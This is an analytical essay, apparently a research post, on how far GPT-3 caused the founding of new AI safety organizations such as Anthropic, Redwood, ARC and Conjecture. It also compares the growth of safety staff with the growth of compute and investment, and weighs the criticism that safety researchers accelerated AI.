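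Biosecurity had its own alarming event when COVID-19 spread around the world a few months before GPT-3 came out. At least 1Day Sooner and Alvea were direct responses to the pandemic, so their founding is weak evidence about whether money and people would have produced new groups without such an event.

Part of this problem doesn't arise in animal welfare and global health. Since 2018, Charity Entrepreneurship has trained people to start charities and given them their first funding. Between 2019 and 2021, its graduates started several charities, including the Fish Welfare Initiative, the Lead Exposure Elimination Project and the Shrimp Welfare Project. No sudden advance in technology explains these charities, so they show that effective altruism could turn money and ambitious people into new organizations without one. But the incubator deliberately produced several charities a year, so the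 number it started can't show whether groups were forming faster because donors had become richer.

The 2022 headcount of AI safety lists nine groups founded in 2021 and 2022, compared with at least five biosecurity groups founded over three years. That could mean something specific to AI attracted founders. The FTX Future Fund had spent more on biological and other catastrophes than on AI by June 2022, so its priorities alone would not explain a larger number of AI groups. However, the AI list came from a deliberate search for every organization, and a similar search in biosecurity might find just as many.

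I think the comparison suggests that money and trained people played a moderate role. It doesn't show that they would have been enough on their own, because the two most similar causes both had a shock in the same year.

### Whether the research required large language models

If GPT-3 was the main cause, we would expect the new groups to have planned research that needed large language models. The table sorts the nine groups by their first agendas, with percentages calculated from the same headcount.

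| Did the first agenda require language models? | Organizations | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Anthropic, Redwood, Conjecture | 37 | 54% |
| For some projects | FAR | 10 | 14% |
| No | ARC, Aligned AI, Encultured AI | 8 | 12% |
| Unclear | Center for AI Safety, Apart Research | 14 | 20% |

More than half of the people worked at groups that needed language models, but only Anthropic's plans clearly required models of roughly GPT-3's size. Redwood used a model with less than twice as many parameters as GPT-2. Redwood's Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled that in 2021 they were also thinking beyond chatbots, to future language models that would choose actions, and wanted a classifier that could stop such a system from doing something harmful.

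In October 2021, Redwood's leaders guessed that less than half of the useful work possible with existing systems had been done, so they did not think a lack of capable models was holding alignment research back. They thought there might be ten or more projects as valuable as the early experiments on learning from human feedback. Some of those experiments used simulated robots and games, so part of the backlog probably existed before GPT-3 because there were too few people and institutions to do the work. GPT-3 may also have created a lot of new research to do.

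Interest in aligning existing kinds of AI was also growing before GPT-3 had time to influence it. Hubinger's biggest project of 2020 was an overview of 11 proposals for aligning advanced systems built with current methods. He published it at the end of May 2020, within days of the GPT-3 paper, so he must have written nearly all of it without seeing the model. He did the work at MIRI, whose leaders were skeptical of such proposals.

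Aligned AI's agenda grew out of a problem that isn't specific to language models. In 2020, Stuart Armstrong argued that many safety problems come down to what a system does when its situation no longer resembles its training data. He called this "model splintering", and his company's work on value extrapolation addresses much the same problem. Robots and film recommendation systems can have this problem too.

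### Who moved first

If direct knowledge of GPT-3 led people to found organizations, those who knew it best should have acted first. The order is roughly as follows:

1. EleutherAI's volunteers, who had no inside knowledge of GPT-3, came together in July 2020.
2. Several of GPT-3's builders announced in December 2020 that they were leaving OpenAI, and then founded Anthropic.
3. Christiano, who had advised on the scaling work, left OpenAI in January 2021 and announced ARC in April.
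4. Redwood started in mid-2021 with one employee who had worked on GPT-3.
5. FAR and Conjecture started later in 2021, and most of the other groups in 2022.

People closer to GPT-3 generally started their organizations earlier. EleutherAI is an exception, but a group of volunteers on a chat server can start in a day because it doesn't need the investors and staff that a company does.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people closest to GPT-3 were also closest to the disputes inside OpenAI. They would have left first whether they were reacting to the model or to their managers. To separate the two explanations, we need to look at people who were exposed to only GPT-3 or only the disputes.

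Most of the GPT-3 authors, including Radford and Sutskever, did not join Amodei's group, though Sutskever had been in conflict with Amodei and had no reason to join. Chris Olah joined, although he was not an author of either the GPT-3 paper or the scaling laws paper. These cases suggest that personal trust affected who left at least as much as knowledge of the model did.

The reaction outside OpenAI was also weaker than would be expected if GPT-3 had shocked the whole field. Google and DeepMind had researchers who could judge GPT-3 better than almost anyone else outside OpenAI, but none of the groups in the 2022 headcount began as a breakaway from either company's safety staff.

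### How directly founders named GPT-3

The next table grades the link between GPT-3 and each organization's founding. "Named at the time" means the founders gave GPT-3, or the progress in language models it represented, as a reason when they started. "Named only later" means they gave such a reason only afterwards. "Inferred by others" means other people inferred the link from timing, funding or research agenda. "Contradicted" means the founders' main stated reason points away from language models. As far as I know, no founder has explicitly denied that GPT-3 had any influence.

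| Organization | People in 2022 | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Volunteers, not in the count | Named at the time | It formed to copy GPT-3 |
| Conjecture | 10 | Named at the time | Its founders cited short timelines and the scaling hypothesis |
| Anthropic | 15 | Named only later | Amodei linked the group's beliefs to GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2023 |
| Redwood Research | 12 | Inferred by others | It studied language models, but Shlegeris gave other reasons for the founding |
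| FAR | 10 | Inferred by others | Its early funding was for research on language models |
| Center for AI Safety | 10 | Inferred by others | Timing only |
| Apart Research | 4 | Inferred by others | Timing only |
| Encultured AI | 2 | Inferred by others | Timing only |
| ARC | 2 | Contradicted | Christiano mainly wanted to return to theory |
| Aligned AI | 4 | Contradicted | Armstrong wanted to work on a neglected problem he had studied for years |

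I put Conjecture in the highest group because its founders met through the attempt to copy GPT-3. That grade is generous, because the company's announcement emphasized scaling in general rather than GPT-3.

GPT-3's role is hardest to judge for Anthropic. The company's 2021 announcement did not give GPT-3 as a reason its founders left OpenAI. Amodei connected the departure to GPT-2 and GPT-3 in an interview in Fortune (2023). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI*, he said again in a later podcast that a belief in scaling was one of his main reasons for leaving.

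But in another interview, Amodei said that he left because he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, not because of technical disagreements. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer, his OpenAI departure* reports that he had led the GPT-3 project but found that people above him made the important decisions about governance, safety research and how to release models. The two explanations are compatible if his belief in scaling made him care about those decisions. A reader who gives more weight to the second could still reasonably change Anthropic's grade to "contradicted".

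Each share below is the number of people at organizations with a given grade divided by 69, the total for all nine groups in the headcount.

| Grade | People | Share of 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Named at the time | 10 | 14% |
| Named only later | 15 | 22% |
| Inferred by others | 38 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 6 | 9% |

Founders therefore linked language models to the creation of groups that employed 25 of the 69 people, or 36%. If Anthropic moves to "contradicted", this share falls to 14% and the "contradicted" share rises to 30%. The estimate of Anthropic's safety staff ranged from 5 to 40, so these percentages could change considerably even without new evidence about its founders' motives.

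These figures don't estimate how many jobs GPT-3 created. The people at Conjecture might have worked on alignment somewhere else, and GPT-3 might have influenced a group whose founders never mentioned it. The share in the "inferred" row is large mainly because most founders have said little about the subject.

### Existence, date, size and subject

GPT-3 could have made an organization's founders start earlier, let them raise more money, or changed what they studied, even if it was not the reason the organization exists.

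The evidence that GPT-3 caused the founding of an organization is good for EleutherAI, fairly good for Conjecture, and much weaker for Anthropic. Anthropic's founders had strong beliefs about scaling and serious complaints about OpenAI's leaders before May 2020, and might have left eventually even if GPT-3 had been a disappointment. The founders' reasons for starting Redwood, FAR and ARC did not depend on GPT-3.

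GPT-3 may have brought forward Anthropic's founding by giving OpenAI's staff a product to argue about. It may therefore have brought forward ARC's founding too, but this requires two guesses, that GPT-3 hastened Anthropic's founding and that Anthropic's founding hastened ARC's. MIRI's change of strategy explains the date of Redwood's founding at least as well as GPT-3 does, because Shlegeris was among the people whose work had lost its purpose.

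GPT-3 is more likely to have affected the size of the new organizations. Anthropic's founders could point to it when they asked investors for hundreds of millions of dollars, and Open Philanthropy was interested in experiments on language models when it first funded Redwood. But although GPT-3 could make a grant look more worthwhile, donors' wealth also limited how large these organizations could be.

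The strongest evidence is for GPT-3's influence on what the new organizations studied. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals recommended language models for several kinds of research, FAR hired engineers to study them, and Redwood built its first experiment around one. Even groups that would have started anyway now had access to systems that wrote coherent text and failed in interesting ways. Without GPT-3, more of them would probably have studied image classifiers, game-playing systems or smaller language models.

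### The case for GPT-3 as the main cause

OpenAI's senior staff had been arguing since 2017, but Amodei's group did not leave until 2020, the year GPT-3 came out, so the dispute alone can't explain when they left. GPT-3 showed that scaling still worked at more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and OpenAI began selling it within weeks. This made the question of who should control such systems much more urgent, even for people who had expected scaling to work.

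GPT-3 also affected some of the other causes. It was good enough to sell, which gave OpenAI's staff something new to argue about. Investors could take Anthropic seriously because its founders had built GPT-3. Researchers could now experiment on language models, so Open Philanthropy had more projects to fund. If these effects were large, treating GPT-3, money and OpenAI's disputes as independent causes would understate GPT-3's influence.

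Founders might also leave GPT-3 out of their accounts because it seemed too obvious to mention. Christiano told TIME that in 2012 a person would think about alignment only if they were really obsessed with humanity's long-term future, or unusually excited about AI. By the time of the interview, he thought it was much easier to see how existing systems might lead to future dangers. The interview took place after ChatGPT's release, so GPT-3 was only part of this change. But an advance that makes a risk easier to imagine could influence many decisions about jobs and grants without anyone giving it as a reason.

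Each of the other causes leaves something important unexplained. Disputes at OpenAI don't explain Redwood's research or Conjecture's founders. MIRI could have released only a few people to the new groups. Money and trained people explain why new groups could form, but not why so many of them studied language models, when most of the field's earlier work had used other systems or no systems at all. GPT-3 is at least plausibly connected to more of the new groups than any of these causes is.

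### The case against

A plausible connection to many groups is a low standard for identifying the main cause. Almost everyone who worked on AI safety after 2020 had heard of GPT-3, so it is usually possible to find a connection. Effective altruism also supplied founders, donors or staff to nearly every group on the list. By this standard, the movement's growth in size and funding is at least as good a candidate.

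The most influential founders, including Amodei, Christiano and Shlegeris, already believed before GPT-3 that AI might be dangerous and that somebody should work on the problem.

When founders explained what had changed, they mostly cited institutional problems, such as leaders they no longer trusted or the lack of a place devoted to alignment. These reasons are specific and fit what the founders did next. To treat GPT-3 as the real cause, we would have to assume that the founders misunderstood or concealed their motives, and there is no direct evidence of that for most of the groups.

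Effective altruists were also starting charities for fish and for children exposed to lead at about the same time, so it is risky to treat the new AI safety groups as a sign of a shock in AI. If GPT-3 had failed, some of the same donors and ambitious graduates would probably still have started AI safety organizations in 2021 and 2022, though perhaps fewer, with smaller budgets and less interest in language models.

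I think most of these organizations probably exist for reasons other than GPT-3. GPT-3 more plausibly influenced what they studied and, especially for Anthropic, how much money they could raise.

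## Growth in safety work compared with growth in capabilities

From 2019 to 2022, the number of people working on technical AI safety grew about as fast as OpenAI's staff and faster than private investment in AI, but far more slowly than the compute developers used to train their largest models. Some critics see a worse problem in GPT-3 itself, which was built by people who worried about AI and may have brought the danger closer by more than the new safety groups could make up for.

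### Yearly growth factors

A growth factor of 1.5 means that a quantity grew 50% a year.

| Measure | Around 2019–2022 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff | 1.5 | 1.3 (2022–2025) |
| Philanthropic spending on AI safety | 1.4 | – |
| Private investment in AI | 1.25 | 1.45 (2022–2025) |
| OpenAI's staff | 1.5 (2017–2021) | 1.8 (2021–2025) |
| Cost of training the most compute-intensive models | 2.4 (since 2016) | 3.5 (latest estimate) |
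| Compute used to train the largest models | 4–5 | 5 |

The factor for safety staff is very uncertain, and the headcounts are compatible with anything from 1.15 to 2.1.

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, found in *Training compute of frontier AI models* that compute grew 4–5 times a year by several methods, using data up to May 2024. At that rate, compute grows 64- to 125-fold in three years, while safety staff grew three- or fourfold. Part of the growth in compute comes from cheaper chips, so cost is a fairer comparison with grants. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

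Nobody has shown that safety research needs to grow as fast as compute. A fivefold increase in compute lowers a model's loss by only about 8%, according to the scaling law for compute. A small field could keep up if safety methods that work on one model also work on much larger ones, but probably not if each generation of models brings new kinds of failure.

The comparison is more favorable to safety when capabilities are measured by investment. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, private investment in AI rose from $58 billion in 2019 to $145 billion in 2021, then fell to $113 billion in 2022. Philanthropists spent about 7 cents on AI safety for every $100 of this investment in 2019, and about 9 cents in 2022. If the comparison ended in 2021 instead, the annual growth factor for investment would be 1.6 rather than 1.25.

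These data are a poor measure of spending on advanced AI. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) lists $2.5 billion for a Chinese maker of electric vehicles as the largest private investment of 2022. The data also include money raised by a company that safety researchers founded, Anthropic, whose $580 million funding round was the third largest in the United States. They leave out what Google and Microsoft spent on their own research. Stanford also revises its totals as it finds more companies. Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* (2022) put investment in 2021 at $93.5 billion, about a third less than the current figure.

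Staff numbers at the leading laboratories are patchy for these years. OpenAI had about 60 employees in 2017 and 300 in 2021. DeepMind had over 1,000 when it reported its 2020 accounts, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. If McAleese's count of 20 safety researchers there in 2022 is about right, they were roughly 2% of its staff. Staff costs can't replace a headcount, because bonuses and shares can change them without anyone leaving. DeepMind's staff costs fell from nearly $1.2 billion to $731 million in one year, according to The Decoder's *DeepMind's 2022 financials reveal 39% cut in staff costs, 40% profit decrease*.

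### The comparison up to 2026

A reader of McAleese's 2025 count compared its 21% yearly growth in safety staff with growth of perhaps 30–40% in the AI capabilities field. Both numbers need correcting. The 21% is too low because McAleese's method overstates the early size of the safety field. His published totals, 277 people in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, imply growth of 29% a year, although some of that increase came from a more thorough search.

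The reader based the 30–40% figure on OpenAI's growth from about 300 to 3,000 people since 2021, the more than tripling of Anthropic and DeepMind, and the doubling of yearly machine learning papers every two years. Tripling in four years is 32% a year and doubling in two is 41%, so the range fits the growth in papers and the minimum growth at Anthropic and DeepMind. OpenAI grew 78% a year. Anthropic had about 40 employees in the spring of 2022 and thousands when Epoch AI published its *New AI Companies Data Hub* in 2025, so its staff more than doubled each year on average. This agrees with *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, which reports that staff at some leading companies were at least doubling each year and the capital they received was tripling.

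Many of those employees do not make AI more capable. Epoch AI's *AI lab job postings* found that the increase in vacancies was concentrated in technical jobs that help customers use AI. Epoch AI's *AI companies* warns that OpenAI's total includes support staff, while similar staff at Google may not be counted as AI staff. Even so, the number of safety staff seems to have kept pace with the laboratories' growth until about 2022 and fallen behind since.

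Money and compute moved further ahead of safety work. Private investment in AI reached $345 billion in 2025, three times the 2022 figure. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. In its summary of the 2026 report, Stanford HAI concluded that responsible AI was not keeping pace with capability. It counted 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, though some of that rise may reflect wider use of AI and better reporting.

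### The criticism that safety researchers sped up AI

The complaint predates GPT-3. The 2017 post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* pointed out that the people who first warned about superintelligent AI had wanted to solve alignment before anyone rushed to make AI more powerful. GPT-3 prompted LessWrong users to take up the question again in August 2020. In 2025, a critic who had supported a training program for safety researchers made the most detailed case against Anthropic's founders, calling them "moderate accelerationists" in effect.

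The critic relied heavily on reporting by the journalist Karen Hao. In 2019, Amodei told Hao that his team wanted a language model strong enough for people to have a meaningful conversation with it about human values. This was partly a safety project, but it led him to help scale up GPT-2. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all 10,000 chips in Microsoft's new supercomputer at once, at a time when a model trained on a few dozen chips counted as large. Some colleagues preferred to scale more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible and then delay releasing it, to give the company a lead and time to work on safety.

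OpenAI ended the delay within weeks by publishing the paper and opening the API. Competitors could already learn from the scaling laws paper what to expect from larger models. The critic also blamed learning from human feedback, which Christiano, Amodei and others had developed as an alignment method, for making language models good enough to sell. This criticism is hard to dismiss, since OpenAI used the method to train the models that led to ChatGPT.

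Anthropic then became a competitor. In 2023, it said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. A month later, the press reported on an investor presentation in which Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than any available. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* now shows Anthropic's spending on compute growing fourfold every year. The critic acknowledged that Anthropic's early products were not major advances and that it had been less reckless than OpenAI, but thought a company could meet that standard and still be reckless.

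### Whether others would have built GPT-3

The most important reply is that larger models were coming anyway. In the 2020 debate, one LessWrong user argued that Microsoft had already trained a model with 17 billion parameters and Nvidia one with 8.3 billion, almost as side projects, because bigger models plainly worked better. In this user's view, OpenAI's conviction might have gained it a few years at most. Another user answered that a few years was a lot if powerful AI might be only a decade or two away. This second user thought companies often ignore obvious opportunities, and noted that nobody had announced a comparable model in the 86 days since the GPT-3 paper. Google had published GShard, with 600 billion parameters, but it uses only a small part of its network for each token, so its parameter count isn't comparable to GPT-3's.

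Other organizations took about a year to announce models with as many parameters as GPT-3:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Announced | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei | 200 billion | April 2021 | 11 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion | May 2021 | 12 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | August 2021 | 15 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | October 2021 | 17 |
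| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2021 | 19 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | April 2022 | 23 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | May 2022 | 24 |

Models of similar size can differ in ability, and Huawei trained its largest model on far less text than OpenAI used for GPT-3. But announcement dates can make competitors look slower than they were. DeepMind later reported that it had trained Gopher in November and December 2020, about six months after the GPT-3 paper, but it did not announce the model for another year.

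The table shows that other companies had the skills and money, but not that they would have used them without GPT-3, because every model in it came after GPT-3. Hao reported that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI's safety team in 2019, had already circulated a memo in favor of scaling. Researchers at Google and Meta asked for more computing power, but by her account their leaders did not commit to it until ChatGPT came out. PaLM complicates that account, since Google published it seven months before ChatGPT and it lies close to Epoch's trend line.

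Google's T5, from October 2019, used about a tenth as much training compute as GPT-3. Epoch's curves for the largest language models show compute growing five- to tenfold a year. At those rates, someone else would have reached GPT-3's level roughly between October 2020 and March 2021, five to ten months after OpenAI did. The critic guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That is a larger claim about the whole company, and it could still be right, because OpenAI's own models helped set the growth rates used in this calculation.

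GPT-3 did not visibly speed up the growth of training compute. Epoch finds that growth among the ten largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, close to GPT-3's release, probably because language models had caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. The 90% interval for the date of the slowdown runs from April 2019 to December 2021. Growth might also have slowed more without GPT-3, so the slowdown does not rule out that its builders contributed to faster growth.

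### Whether early scaling made later progress safer

Some people at OpenAI thought that scaling early could reduce risk by leaving less of an overhang, the room for a sudden jump later that Andy Jones feared in 2020. Christiano has written that this effect looked real in hindsight. He guessed that avoiding an overhang did more good than all the extra safety work people would have done if AI had progressed more slowly.

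The critic replied that using more chips also causes manufacturers to make more. Epoch's *Trends in AI* provides evidence for this: the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An early demonstration can therefore use up one overhang and attract the money for the hardware that creates the next. The argument for scaling early is strongest when the hardware already exists and its supply will not grow much in response, which became less true once language models were profitable.

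### Whether safety research needed a leading laboratory

Most of the early safety research did not need the newest or largest models. The best support for the claim that safety researchers need large models is Anthropic's finding that safety training made only its smaller models worse at some tests, but even Anthropic's largest model was much smaller than GPT-3. Redwood and ARC began with still smaller models or none. Evaluations of dangerous abilities are an exception, because people learn little about a new model by testing an older one, though ARC could test GPT-4 without training a model of its own.

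A leading company may also be able to change how its competitors behave. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. Amodei hoped to start a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. Anthropic may have influenced them, but the timing doesn't show that its influence was decisive, because the British government had asked AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit that November, and Christiano had been developing and promoting the idea from outside Anthropic. Critics thought such policies assumed that companies could keep scaling safely, and Anthropic could rewrite its own.

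### How much extra safety work would make up for lost time

Suppose GPT-3 caused AI to reach every later level of capability a year earlier. If the safety field grows by 50% a year, it would have a third fewer people when AI reached each level, so GPT-3 would have to enlarge the field by half to offset the acceleration. If the acceleration were six months, GPT-3 would have to enlarge the field by about 22%.

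The nine groups founded in 2021 and 2022 had 69 of the 277 safety researchers in 2022. If none of those 69 would have worked on safety without GPT-3, then GPT-3 enlarged the field by a third, enough to offset about eight months. That assumption is much too generous, since some of them had only changed jobs within the field, but the estimate also leaves out anyone GPT-3 drew into older groups. It also treats all research as equally useful, though an hour spent on a real language model may have been more useful than an hour spent on a hypothetical one.

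The answer also depends on what the people involved would have done otherwise, as a former MIRI employee pointed out about OpenAI in 2020. If OpenAI had never existed, its researchers might have left AI, joined Google, or done the same work somewhere with less interest in safety. The person asking the question chose to assume they would all still have worked in the field, which makes OpenAI's effect look smaller than if they had vanished. The researchers' former colleagues could best judge which assumption is realistic, but they also have the most reasons to be careful about what they say in public.
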